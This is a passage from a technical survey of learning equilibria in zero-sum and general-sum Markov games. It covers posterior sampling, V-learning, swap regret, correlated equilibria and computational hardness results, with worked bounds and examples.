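A player who only wants the value of the game can still succeed. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces optimism with *posterior sampling*, as *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* does for games that never end. Before each episode, the player draws a game from a probability distribution over the games she might be in, then plays her part of its equilibrium. Her draws vary widely where she has little data, and this variation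 makes her explore. She doesn't have to compute bonuses or solve a general-sum stage game.

The proof uses the fact that, given the data, the true game is distributed exactly like the game she draws. On average, the two therefore have the same value, and she loses only because the drawn game predicts the results of her play imperfectly. Over $K$ episodes, her expected shortfall from the value of the game is at most of order

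$$HS\sqrt{ABHK\log(SABHK)},$$

whatever learning algorithm her opponent uses. Its average per episode falls to $\varepsilon$ after about $H^3S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithms. This number does not belong in the table, for two reasons. Yueh and colleagues assume the same transition rule at every step, and a small shortfall does not imply an approximate Nash equilibrium. In the matching-coins game, a player who always shows heads against a fair coin gets exactly the value of the game, yet a better opponent could easily exploit her.

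### Replacing the number of states

Bounds proportional to $S$ are useless for a game like Go, where the players will never see most positions even once. *Function approximation* lets the learner generalise from the states she has seen. In the simplest version, which Xie and colleagues use, each state and joint action comes with a known list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a,b)$, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The bonus no longer depends on a count of visits but on how well past data cover the features of the entry:

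$$\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_{\text{past visits}}\phi\,\phi^\top .$$

If every entry has its own feature, this becomes the familiar bonus $\beta/\sqrt{1+t}$ after $t$ visits. The algorithm needs about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes regardless of the number of states, and setting $d=SAB$ gives the OMVI-SM row of the table. Chen, Zhou and Gu (2022), in *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games*, assume instead that the transition rule is a weighted mixture of $d$ known rules. They need about $d^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, but describing an arbitrary game this way takes $d=S^2AB$ rules, so the method helps only if the mixture is short.

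For neural networks and other general classes of functions, a measure of complexity replaces $d$. One such measure, the *eluder dimension*, is roughly the length of the longest sequence of observations in which a learner who has fitted all the previous ones can still mispredict the next. Jin, Liu and Yu (2022), in *The Power of Exploiter*, pair the main player with an "exploiter" who looks for weaknesses in the main player's current policy, so that the data reveal them. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Towards General Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, cover both self-play and play against an arbitrary opponent. These results bound the number of episodes but not the computation, since the algorithms have to search through all functions that fit the data. Feng and colleagues add that all of these methods use functions of the joint action, so they are still affected by the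 growth in the number of action combinations.

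## How can players avoid paying for every combination of actions?

The exploring algorithms of the last section estimate a payoff for every pair of actions, so their bounds contain the factor $AB$. In a matrix game, players can avoid these estimates if each runs a *no-regret* algorithm, whose regret against her best fixed action grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Standard algorithms have a regret of about $\sqrt{AT}$ after $T$ rounds, as Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026) recall in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*. This holds against any opponent, even if the player sees only her own rewards.

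Suppose both players do this and end up with regrets $R_1$ and $R_2$. Let $u$ be the max-player's expected payoff, and let $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\nu$ be the players' average strategies. Then

$$\max_\mu u(\mu,\bar\nu)-\min_\nu u(\bar\mu,\nu)=\frac{R_1+R_2}{T}\approx\frac{\sqrt A+\sqrt B}{\sqrt T}.$$

The left side is the sum of what the players could gain by deviating from their average strategies. It falls to $\varepsilon$ after about $(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Q-FTRL relies on the same fact in each stage game, but it needs a simulator.

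The obvious way to extend this to Markov games is to treat each policy as one action. With ten states, ten steps and two actions, a player has $2^{100}$ deterministic Markov policies, so the regret bound becomes useless. But a single agent in a Markov decision process has just as many policies and can still learn efficiently by using the states, and a better algorithm might do the same against an opponent.

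### A best response that is hard to find

The parity-with-noise result of Bai and colleagues means that no such algorithm is likely to run in polynomial time. In essence, the state of their game is whether a lamp is on, and the lamp starts off. At every step but the last, the min-player shows a coin, and the max-player decides at the same moment whether the coin counts. The lamp switches if the coin counts and shows heads. At the last step, the min-player says "on" or "off", and the max-player receives 1 if this matches the lamp.

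The min-player follows a fixed policy that uses memory. She tosses a fair coin at each step and has a secret set of steps. At the end, she says "on" if an odd number of the coins at the secret steps showed heads and "off" otherwise, but in a random 10% of episodes she says the opposite. If the max-player counts exactly the secret steps, she wins 90% of the time. If her choice of steps is wrong, whether by one step or many, she wins only half the time, because whether the lamp matches the announcement is then as random as a fair coin toss.

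With 40 coins, 300 episodes contain enough information to identify the secret set. The secret set will match about 90% of the announcements, and almost certainly no other set will match even 75%. But the max-player would have to check $2^{40}$ sets, about a trillion. If the min-player always told the truth, the max-player could find the set by solving a system of linear equations. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works when some announcements are false.

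The same game shows why low regret is hard to achieve against an opponent who changes her policy between episodes. Before each episode, the min-player could toss all her coins and decide what to say at the end. During the episode she would only follow this list of choices, ignoring the lamp and the history, so her policy would be Markov. To have low regret, the other player would have to do nearly as well as the policy that counts the secret steps, so her algorithm would solve the parity problem.

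Nash-VI avoids this difficulty because it controls both players, so neither of them has a secret.

### Opponents who make the state uninformative

In the lamp game, the obstacle is computing time. Other opponents force a player to play exponentially many episodes even if she has unlimited computing time. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) constructs such an opponent for a player who cannot see the opponent's actions. The player earns a reward at the end only if she picks the correct one of two actions at every step. Each step has two states, and the correct action depends on the state and on a secret bit for that step. In each episode the opponent randomly chooses which states lie on the path to the reward, so the states look like coin tosses whatever the player does.

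Only the final reward carries information, so the player has to find the best of $2^H$ combinations by trial and error. Her regret against the best fixed policy is at least of order $\min\{\sqrt{2^HK},K\}$ after $K$ episodes. With $H=30$ steps, her regret grows in proportion to $K$ for roughly the first billion episodes.

Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) show in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that the difficulty remains even when the player sees the opponent's actions. They start from a single-agent problem with a hidden state and turn it into a Markov game. The game's visible state records the latest observation, and the opponent chooses the next one. The opponent remembers the whole history, so she can draw each observation with the same probability it would have in the original problem. The player therefore still faces a hidden-state problem, even though she sees every state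 and action in the game.

A hidden-state problem with $O$ observations and $A$ actions becomes a game with only $OA+O$ states and twice as many steps. Some hidden-state problems require exponentially many episodes, so there are games of constant size in which the regret is at least of order $\min\{K,2^H\}$ against one fixed opponent. Even if the opponent has no memory and picks one of $H$ unknown Markov policies at random for each episode, the regret can be at least of order $\min\{K,2^H\}/H$.

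Liu, Wang and Jin show that a player can reduce regret against the best Markov policy to order $\sqrt K$ if the opponent reveals her full policy after each episode. The computation remains hard, even if the player knows the rules and the opponent chooses from a small known set of Markov policies.

### A separate learner at every state

These barriers apply to achieving low regret over whole policies, which finding an equilibrium doesn't require. Backward induction only requires good play in each stage game, given the values of the next states. *V-learning* therefore gives each player a separate no-regret learner for every state and step. Bai and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and Jin and colleagues generalised it in 2021.

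For each state $s$ and step $h$, a player stores a value $V_h(s)$, a count of visits and a policy $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$. The values start at $H+1-h$, the most she could still earn, and the policies start out uniform. When she reaches $s$ at step $h$, she does the following:

1. She draws an action $a$ from $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$, receives a reward $r$ and sees the next state $s'$.
2. She increases the count of visits to $t$.
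3. She updates the value by
$$\widetilde V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\widetilde V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},$$
and sets $V_h(s)$ to the result or to $H+1-h$, whichever is smaller. The bonus $\beta_t$ is about $\sqrt{H^3A/t}$.
4. She passes the action $a$ and the loss $\big(H-r-V_{h+1}(s')\big)/H$ to the learner for this state and step, which returns a new policy.

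The learner can be any suitable algorithm for *adversarial bandits*, problems in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's loss, while an opponent may change the losses in any way. Jin and colleagues use "follow the regularised leader", the method behind Q-FTRL. Without a simulator, the player can't try all her actions at each visit, so she estimates their losses. She divides the loss she saw by the probability with which she chose that action, and counts the loss of every other action as zero. If she chooses an action a tenth of the time, its loss is multiplied by ten each time she chooses it, which makes the estimates correct on average. In practice she adds a small number to the probability so that rare actions don't produce huge estimates.

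In the earlier two-step game, $U$ is worth 1/2 and $W$ is worth 1/3. Suppose the max-player has already learned these values and is in the first state for the tenth time, where her policy shows heads with probability 0.4. She shows heads, earns nothing and moves to $W$. With $H=2$, the step size is $\alpha_{10}=3/12$, so the new value is three quarters of the old one plus a quarter of $1/3+\beta_{10}$. The loss is $(2-1/3)/2=5/6$, and the estimated loss of heads is $(5/6)/0.4$, or about 2.1. None of these calculations uses the min-player's coin. The min-player runs the same procedure with rewards $1-r$.

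The step size is the same as in optimistic Nash Q-learning, and it limits how much errors grow. If $V_{h+1}$ is too high in one episode, the error enters the value of the preceding state and affects that value at all later visits. With this step size, the weights of the error over those visits add up to $1+1/H$. Over $H$ steps, errors therefore grow by a factor of at most $(1+1/H)^H$, which is less than 2.72. With a plain average, the weights would add up to about $\log K$, and the bound would contain the factor $(\log K)^H$.

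### Why one value per state is enough

Nash-VI and Nash Q-learning need a payoff for each pair of actions because they compute an equilibrium of the stage game. V-learning instead has the two players' bandit learners play the stage game against each other, so each player only needs to know how well her own actions do against the ones her opponent actually played.

Let $q_i(a)$ be the expected payoff of the max-player's action $a$ at the $i$-th visit to a state. This is the reward plus the next value, averaged over the min-player's policy at that visit. Let $\alpha_t^i$ be the weight that the value update gives to visit $i$ after $t$ visits. The weights add up to 1. If $\pi^i$ is the max-player's own policy at visit $i$, the no-regret guarantee is

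$$\max_a\sum_{i=1}^t\alpha_t^i\,q_i(a)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^t\alpha_t^i\sum_a\pi^i(a)\,q_i(a)+c\sqrt{\frac{H^3A}{t}} .$$

Most of the weight falls on about the last $t/H$ visits, so the bandit learner's average regret is about $\sqrt{A/(t/H)}$. Multiplying by $H$, the range of the payoffs, gives the last term.

The value update includes the first term on the right, up to sampling error, and the bonus is at least as large as the last term. So with high probability, $V_h(s)$ is at least as large as the left side, which is the most the max-player could get against an opponent who picks one of the $t$ visits at random, with these weights, and plays as the min-player did on that visit. The min-player's values give the corresponding bound for her.

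A bandit learner's regret doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has, so $B$ does not appear. The payoffs $q_i(a)$ are already averaged over the opponent's actions, and the player never has to compute even these averages.

The count of episodes now resembles the one for Nash-VI, but there is one bonus for each of $HS$ states and steps instead of one for each of $HSAB$ entries. After $n$ visits, a state has contributed at most about $2\sqrt{H^3An}$. The $K$ episodes contain $KH$ visits, so the total is at most

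$$2\sqrt{H^3A}\,\sqrt{HS\cdot KH}=2\sqrt{H^5SAK}.$$

Dividing by $K$ gives the average gap, which falls below $\varepsilon$ after about $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If the players have different numbers of actions, $A$ is the larger number. The factor $A$ remains because a player must compare $A$ actions while seeing the result of only one at a time.

### Replaying past visits

The guarantee applies to weighted averages over visits, and the latest policies may be far from equilibrium. The players therefore use certified policies, as in optimistic Nash Q-learning, but they draw from all earlier visits to the current state, regardless of which actions they chose there. A player first picks an episode $k$ at random from the $K$ training episodes. If the players visited the current state $t$ times at this step before episode $k$, she picks the $i$-th visit with probability $\alpha_t^i$ and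 draws an action from the policy she used then. The episode of that visit becomes $k$ for the next step.

Suppose a player has trained for 1,000 episodes of the two-step game and picks episode 900. The players had visited the first state 899 times before then. She draws the 850th visit, plays as she did in episode 850, and reaches $U$. If the players had been in $U$ 430 times before episode 850, she picks one of those visits, perhaps the 410th, which happened in episode 808. She then shows heads with the probability she used in $U$ in that episode.

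This is not a Markov policy, which would use one fixed probability in $U$. What she does in $U$ depends on the number $k$ that she brings from the first step. If she drew an early episode at the first step, she can choose only among visits to $U$ before that episode. The probabilities she uses at the two steps are therefore correlated.

The guarantee holds even if an opponent with a good memory tries to guess $k$ from the player's earlier actions. In the proof, the deviating opponent has an even greater advantage, because she can choose the best continuation separately for each visit the player might have drawn.

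The argument also depends on both players seeing the same state. The max-player's guarantee at $s$ refers to the policies the min-player used at the visits to $s$. The min-player has counted the same visits, so her final policy mixes exactly these policies with the same weights. The players can therefore make their draws independently. If they saw different things, the visits to one of the max-player's infosets might be spread over many of the min-player's infosets, and the policies and weights in her final policy would no longer match those in the max-player's guarantee.

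For zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues also give a version with Markov policies, which needs far less memory because the players don't have to replay old episodes. Each player keeps an upper estimate of her value at each state and never raises it. Her final policy at a state is the weighted average of the policies she used there, up to the last visit at which her opponent's estimate fell. The players have to tell each other these visit numbers at the end, but they need no more episodes than in the original version. The method works because a zero-sum game has a unique value, so each reduction brings an upper estimate closer to it.

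### When the exchange is worthwhile

The first bound for V-learning, from 2020, was $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Tian and colleagues pointed out that one factor of $H$ disappears if the players' policies respond $\sqrt H$ times as strongly to the estimated losses. After $t$ visits to a state, only the last $t/H$ carry much weight, so a bandit learner should react as if it had seen only that many rounds. Jin and colleagues' bound is $H^5S\max(A,B)/\varepsilon^2$.

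The table compares these bounds with Nash-VI for games with ten steps. The entries are multiples of $S/\varepsilon^2$, without constants and logarithms.

| Bound on episodes | $A=B=10$ | $A=B=1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| V-learning, 2020: $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $2\times10^7$ | $2\times10^9$ |
| V-learning, 2021: $H^5S\max(A,B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^6$ | $10^8$ |
| Nash-VI: $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^5$ | $10^9$ |
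| Lower bound: $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $2\times10^4$ | $2\times10^6$ |

V-learning needs ten times as many episodes as Nash-VI when each player has ten actions, but a tenth as many when each has 1,000. The two bounds are equal when the player with fewer actions has $H^2$ of them, which is 100 here. V-learning has no advantage for a single agent, because there are no other players' actions to combine with its own.

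The table leaves out the second term in Nash-VI's bound, which grows with the square of the number of states. For 1,000 states, ten actions per player and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this term alone comes to $10^{12}$ episodes, while V-learning needs about $10^{11}$. V-learning can therefore have the better guarantee in games with many states, even if there are few actions. It also takes less computation, because it updates one bandit learner per step and solves no linear programs.

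V-learning still needs $H^2$ times as many episodes as the lower bound. Jin and colleagues attribute one factor of $H$ to the gradual value updates, which Q-learning also uses. They expect that a finer analysis of the bandit learners, based on how much the losses vary, could remove the other factor.

Q-FTRL removes both factors when a simulator is available, but it works backward through the steps and must finish each one before moving to the preceding one. A player who learns by exploring has to learn all steps at once. The gap still appears to be open in that setting, since even ME-Nash-QL, from 2025, reaches $H^3$ only with a factor of $AB$.

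### Playing alone against an unknown opponent

Since V-learning uses only a player's own observations, she can also run it against an opponent who follows some other procedure. If she never sees her opponent's actions, she cannot learn the transition rule even from unlimited data, but V-learning doesn't need that rule. She cannot expect to compete with the best policy in hindsight, so Tian and colleagues compare her rewards with the value of the game.

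The step size for self-play does not give a useful bound here. Tian and colleagues replace $H$ in the step size with $GH$, which puts more weight on recent visits when $G$ is large, and they obtain a regret of about

$$\sqrt{GH^5SAK}+\frac{KH}{G}.$$

With $G=1$, the second term grows in proportion to $K$. If $G$ grows like $K^{1/3}$, the regret grows like $K^{2/3}$ and doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has.

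Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* that estimates based on old data can lag behind changes in a player's losses. Suppose a player reaches the same second-step state in each of a million episodes. She loses nothing there in the first 990,000 episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average of these losses never rises above 0.01. The estimates passed back to the first step during the last 10,000 episodes therefore add up to at most 100, although she loses 10,000. Forgetting old data faster reduces this lag, but it also discards data that she needs to tell good actions from bad ones. Liu, Luo and colleagues prove that the regret can be of order $K^{2/3}$ for a version of V-learning that restarts its bandit learners at intervals.

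The paper's own algorithm reduces the regret to about $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, where $S$ now counts the states across all steps. It keeps many candidate value tables, each with its own policy. It uses the total losses of whole episodes to weight the candidates, and mixes their policies differently in each state to keep the local estimates consistent with these totals.

The benchmark is also stricter than the value of the game. It is the value the game would have if the opponent could use, in each state, only the strategies she actually played there. If she follows one fixed Markov policy, the benchmark equals what a best response would achieve. Liu, Luo and colleagues also describe low regret against the best fixed policy as well established for players who see their opponent's actions. But the lower bounds of Liu, Wang and Jin rule out such a guarantee in general, and the works that Liu, Luo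 and colleagues cite in support compare the player's results with the value of the game.

The new bound has the best possible dependence on $K$ and $A$, but it exceeds the known lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$. The list of candidates, the memory and the running time all grow exponentially with the number of states. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach the $\sqrt K$ rate remains open.

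## What can be learned when there are many players and interests are not opposed?

If there are more than two players, or two whose interests are not exactly opposed, Nash equilibrium is no longer a realistic target. Computing one is PPAD-complete even in a one-step game, and learning one also takes too much data. Song, Mei and Bai (2022) recall in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* that every learner needs exponentially many samples in the number of players $m$ to find an approximate Nash equilibrium of some one-step games. More computing power would not reduce this requirement, which holds even if each player has two actions and every sample reveals the payoffs without noise.

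Potential games are an exception. In these games, when one player alone changes her policy, a function shared by all players changes by the same amount as her expected return. Song and colleagues let one player at a time improve her policy by ordinary reinforcement learning while the others keep theirs fixed. If each improvement gains her about $\varepsilon$ and the shared function has range $\Phi$, there can be only about $\Phi/\varepsilon$ improvements. Finding each one takes about $H^3S\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so the total is about $\Phi H^3S\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^3$, which grows with the sum of the action counts instead of their product.

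For games without such structure, researchers aim for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

### From the product of the action counts to the largest one

Liu and colleagues gave the first bound for learning general-sum games by exploration. Their algorithms need about

$$\frac{H^4S^2\prod_{i=1}^mA_i}{\varepsilon^2}\text{ episodes}$$

for any of the three kinds of equilibrium, although the Nash version is not computationally efficient. The product appears because the algorithms estimate a payoff for every joint action. With ten players who have ten actions each, that means $10^{10}$ joint actions in every state.

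V-learning removes the product without any change to its training procedure. Each player in effect faces a single opponent made up of all the others. In the example, this opponent has $10^9$ joint actions, but a bandit learner's regret doesn't depend on how many actions its opponent has, just as in two-player games. The number of episodes needed therefore depends on the largest action count, $A=\max_iA_i$, and only logarithmically on the number of players.

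What changes is how the players use their old policies after training. In a zero-sum game, each player can draw from her past visits independently. In other games, independent draws may destroy the equilibrium. Mao and Başar (2021), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, use the one-step game Hawk-Dove as an example of a coarse correlated equilibrium. The first number in each entry is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's:

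$$\begin{pmatrix}4,4&1,5\\5,1&0,0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a mediator picks one of the three entries other than $(0,0)$ with equal probability. Each player expects $10/3$. If the row player ignores the mediator, her opponent still chooses the first column two thirds of the time, so she gets 3 from the first row and $10/3$ from the second. Neither she nor the column player, whose position is symmetric, can gain by ignoring the mediator. If both players keep these frequencies but draw their actions independently, each expects only $28/9$, or about 3.11. The policies are then no longer an equilibrium, because each player could get $10/3$ by always choosing her second action.

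Jin and colleagues therefore give all players the same random seed before they play the final policy. Because the players all see the same states, they can use the seed to pick the same past visit at every step. They need to communicate only once, and each player stores its own old policies instead of a probability for every joint action.

Three groups independently developed versions of this method in 2021. The table compares their bounds with that of Liu and colleagues, leaving out constants and logarithms. The numbers in brackets are for ten players with ten actions each, 100 states, ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

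| | Coarse correlated equilibrium | Correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ ($10^{20}$) | $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ ($10^{20}$) |
| Mao and Başar | $H^6SA/\varepsilon^2$ ($10^{11}$) | |
| Song and colleagues | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ ($10^{10}$) | $H^6SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ ($10^{12}$) |
| Jin and colleagues | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ ($10^{10}$) | $H^5SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ ($10^{11}$) |
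| *Lower bound for every algorithm* | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ ($10^8$) | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ ($10^8$) |

In Mao and Başar's version, a player doesn't even need to know that other players exist. The exponent of the horizon $H$ has fallen slowly. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) considers games in which the other players affect a player only through an aggregate of their actions, and its bound still contains $H^5$.

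### Why correlated equilibrium needs low swap regret

The second column has an extra factor of $A$ for V-learning because, in a correlated equilibrium, a player must also have nothing to gain by deviating after she hears her recommendation. Ordinary regret doesn't measure what she could gain this way. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, where both players always throw the same thing, neither has any regret on average, but a player who had replaced each rock with paper, each paper with scissors and each scissors with rock would have won every round.

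*Swap regret* compares a player's results with the best rule of this kind. For losses $\ell_i$ and policies $\theta_i$ over $t$ visits to a state, V-learning needs a bound on

$$\max_{\psi}\sum_{i=1}^t\alpha_t^i\big(\langle\theta_i,\ell_i\rangle-\langle\psi\diamond\theta_i,\ell_i\rangle\big),$$

where $\alpha_t^i$ is the weight of visit $i$, and $\psi\diamond\theta_i$ is the policy that draws an action from $\theta_i$ and replaces it according to the rule $\psi$. Rules that replace every action by the same one give ordinary regret as a special case.

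Low swap regret is harder to achieve because there are $A^A$ replacement rules but only $A$ fixed actions. One approach is to run a separate learner for each action that might need replacing. If learner $a$ handles $t_a$ of the $t$ rounds, its regret is about $\sqrt{At_a}$. The total is largest when the learners share the rounds equally, and is then about $A\sqrt t$, compared with $\sqrt{At}$ for a single learner. The average regret is therefore $\sqrt A$ times larger, and reducing it to the same level takes $A$ times as many rounds. The learner used by Jin and colleagues has the same extra factor of $\sqrt A$ in its regret.

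### Faster convergence with exact feedback

All these bounds grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The players can do much better if they receive exact expected payoffs instead of samples. Optimistic learners then work especially well, because opponents who use the same method change their policies slowly.

Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, run such a learner at every state and step. After $T$ rounds, the most a player can gain by deviating is of order $(\log A)^2\log T/T$. The best earlier rate was $(\log T)^5/T$. Ignoring all other factors, the old rate gives about 0.5 after a million rounds, and the new one gives about 0.000014. For correlated equilibria, the rate $\log T/T$ was already known, but with a factor of $A^{2.5}$. With 1,000 actions, that factor is about 30 million, while $(\log A)^2$ is about 48.

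These are numbers of rounds, not samples. In each round, an oracle gives every player the expected reward and the distribution of the next state for each of her actions, given the others' current policies. A player who had to estimate these quantities from play would again have sampling errors, which shrink only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

### Getting a Markov policy

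V-learning's final policy depends on the history. A version for zero-sum games outputs a Markov policy, but it doesn't carry over to general-sum games because it relies on each state having a unique value. The algorithms of Liu and colleagues return Markov policies in general-sum games, but the number of samples they need grows with the product of the players' action counts.

The algorithm SPoCMAR, from *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, was the first to return a Markov coarse correlated equilibrium without this product. It keeps a list of joint policies that together reach all the states it has discovered so far, and it repeats the following procedure:

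1. It works backwards from the last step. To collect data for step $h$, it follows each policy on the list, and also uniformly random play, up to step $h-1$. At step $h$, the players then choose their actions with newly started bandit learners.
2. For each state it has already discovered at this step, it sets each player's value to the average of the observed rewards plus next values. Every undiscovered state gets the highest possible value, $H+1-h$.
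3. It records the joint actions that the bandit learners chose in each state. The new policy for that state is to pick one of these joint actions at random.
4. After the first step, it plays the new policy to estimate how often it reaches each state. If the policy reaches an undiscovered state often enough, the algorithm adds it to the list and starts again. Otherwise, it returns the policy.

The players discover at least one new combination of state and step in each repetition, so there are at most about $HS$ repetitions. As in Q-FTRL, the result is Markov because the next values are already fixed when the players learn at step $h$. Q-FTRL needs a simulator, but here the players use the list of policies to return to the states they need.

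The high values for undiscovered states ensure that the final policy is an approximate equilibrium of the real game. The policy is an approximate equilibrium of an imaginary game in which reaching an undiscovered state earns every player the maximum reward from then on. It rarely reaches undiscovered states, so it is worth almost the same to each player in both games. A deviation is worth no more in the real game than in the imaginary one, so no player can gain much by deviating in the real game.

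SPoCMAR needs about $H^{10}S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ episodes. For the example in the table, that is $10^{20}$, the same as for Liu and colleagues' method and $10^{10}$ times as many as for V-learning. With twenty players instead of ten, Liu and colleagues' method needs $10^{30}$ episodes, while the number for SPoCMAR barely changes. SPoCMAR also requires shared randomness during training, which V-learning doesn't.

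With a simulator, learning Markov policies takes far fewer samples, as the bound for Q-FTRL shows. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extends this kind of result to players who do not fully trust the simulator. Each player $i$ judges a policy by its worst result over all transition rules within a distance $\rho_i$ of the simulated one. The algorithm returns a Markov policy and uses about $SAH^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ samples, where $D$ is the largest value of $\min\{H,1/\rho_i\}$ across players. Earlier guarantees for this problem grew with the product of the players' action counts.

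### One rule for every step

In an endless discounted game, one might also want a stationary policy, but as explained earlier, computing even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. The obstacle is computation rather than a lack of data, so no learning algorithm can avoid it.

The proof in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* starts from a circuit whose wires carry numbers between 0 and 1. Each gate requires its output to be close to some function of its inputs, and the wires may form loops. Finding numbers that satisfy every gate is PPAD-complete. The proof turns each wire into a state where one player chooses between two actions, and the probability of the second action represents the number on the wire. The rewards and transitions let a player gain by deviating if a gate is violated, so an equilibrium solves the circuit. The proof needs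 a policy that does not depend on the step. Otherwise, the same state could have different probabilities at different visits, and the numbers around a loop would not have to be consistent.

These games are turn-based, so the result is really about Nash equilibria. This left open whether coarse correlated equilibria are hard to compute in their own right. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, from July 2026, answers this question with single-controller games in which both players affect the rewards and their separate action frequencies need not form a Nash equilibrium. The proof again uses a circuit, but it must work with correlated actions. It does this by rewarding the other player for matching the controller's action, which forces her frequencies to copy the controller's whenever those are close to 0 or 1.

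Both hardness results hold for a fixed discount factor and a fixed accuracy if the policy must be an equilibrium from every starting state. If it only has to be an equilibrium from the game's initial distribution, the proofs require either an accuracy that increases with the size of the game or an unproved conjecture, "PCP for PPAD".

Games with a single controller become easy again if the players may share a random seed at the start and use it to choose among stationary policies. The other players cannot influence which states occur, so the controller's payoff is linear in how often she visits each state and takes each action there. Once these frequencies are fixed, the other players' payoffs are linear in their own policies. All players can therefore run efficient no-regret algorithms, and the average of their play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. This equilibrium is not a stationary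 Markov policy, because the seed correlates the players' actions across states.

### Can players learn without any shared randomness?

V-learning's players train independently but need a common random seed to play the learned policy afterwards. They would not need the seed if their play during training were already a coarse correlated equilibrium on average. This holds exactly when every player has low regret over the episodes against all policies, including history-dependent ones. Independent no-regret learners achieve this in matrix games. The earlier hardness results for Markov games concern arbitrary opponents, so they do not directly apply when all players run the same algorithm.

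History-dependent deviations make the problem difficult. Suppose an opponent in a ten-step coin game shows only heads in half of the episodes and only tails in the other half. A player who wants to match the opponent's coins gets five matches on average from any Markov policy. If the player instead copies the opponent's first coin at every later step, the average rises to 9.5, because the opponent shows the same side throughout each episode.

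Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, turn this observation into a hardness proof. Suppose an algorithm produces a list of $T$ joint policies in which the players act independently, and a policy drawn uniformly from the list is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Foster and colleagues call this a *sparse* equilibrium. Independent learners with low regret would produce such a list simply by playing $T$ episodes. The proof shows that anyone who can find a sparse equilibrium of Markov policies can also find a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game $G$:

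1. Construct a Markov game in which the players repeat $G$ many times. The state records only their latest actions.
2. Run the algorithm to get $T$ joint policies.
3. Consider a player who knows the list but not which policy was drawn. She gives every policy the same weight at first. After each step, she multiplies each weight by the probability that the policy gave to the action she saw her opponent take. Her forecast of the next action is the weighted average over the list.
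4. At each step, she plays a best response to her forecast. If the players' strategies were far from a Nash equilibrium of $G$ at most steps, at least one player could make a substantial profit in this way. But the list is an equilibrium, so this is impossible.
5. At some step and state, one of the policies must therefore prescribe an approximate Nash equilibrium of $G$. Check every combination of step, state and policy until you find it.

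The third step works because the total error of the forecasts grows only like $\log T$. For a million policies, $\log T$ is about 14, so over 10,000 repetitions the forecast probabilities are off by less than three percentage points on average. If she can't tell two policies apart, they predict almost the same actions, so it doesn't matter which one was drawn. $T$ would have to grow exponentially with a power of the size of the game to keep her from learning enough.

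Finding a sparse equilibrium of Markov policies is therefore PPAD-complete with two players, even when the rules are known and one central program controls both. This also means that V-learning cannot guarantee low regret over its own training episodes unless PPAD-complete problems are easy. The result does not apply to its final policy, because that policy mixes far more policies. Foster and colleagues show how to write it as a mixture of at most $K^{KHS+1}$ policies after $K$ episodes. For 1,000 episodes of the earlier two-step game, this bound has about 12,000 digits. The players never write the mixture down, because they can sample from it using the seed and their records.

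If the listed policies may depend on the history, the argument has a gap. The other players could notice a deviation and punish the deviator for the rest of the episode, so deviating might not benefit her. Foster and colleagues close the gap by adding a third player, the *kibitzer*, a Yiddish word for an onlooker who offers advice. At each step, the kibitzer names one of the other two players and an action that player should have taken. She receives whatever that player would have gained by switching to it, and that player loses the same amount. The others cannot punish her, because some advice always gets her at least zero. If the other two are not close to a Nash equilibrium of $G$, good advice gets her more. Whether two players can efficiently find a sparse equilibrium of history-dependent policies remains open.

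With many players and unknown rules, the amount of data needed also becomes an obstacle. Foster and colleagues prove that finding a sparse equilibrium takes a number of queries exponential in $m$, unless the list is exponentially long. This holds even with a simulator that gives the exact transition probabilities. V-learning can find a coarse correlated equilibrium from polynomially many episodes, so the exponential requirement comes from doing without shared randomness.

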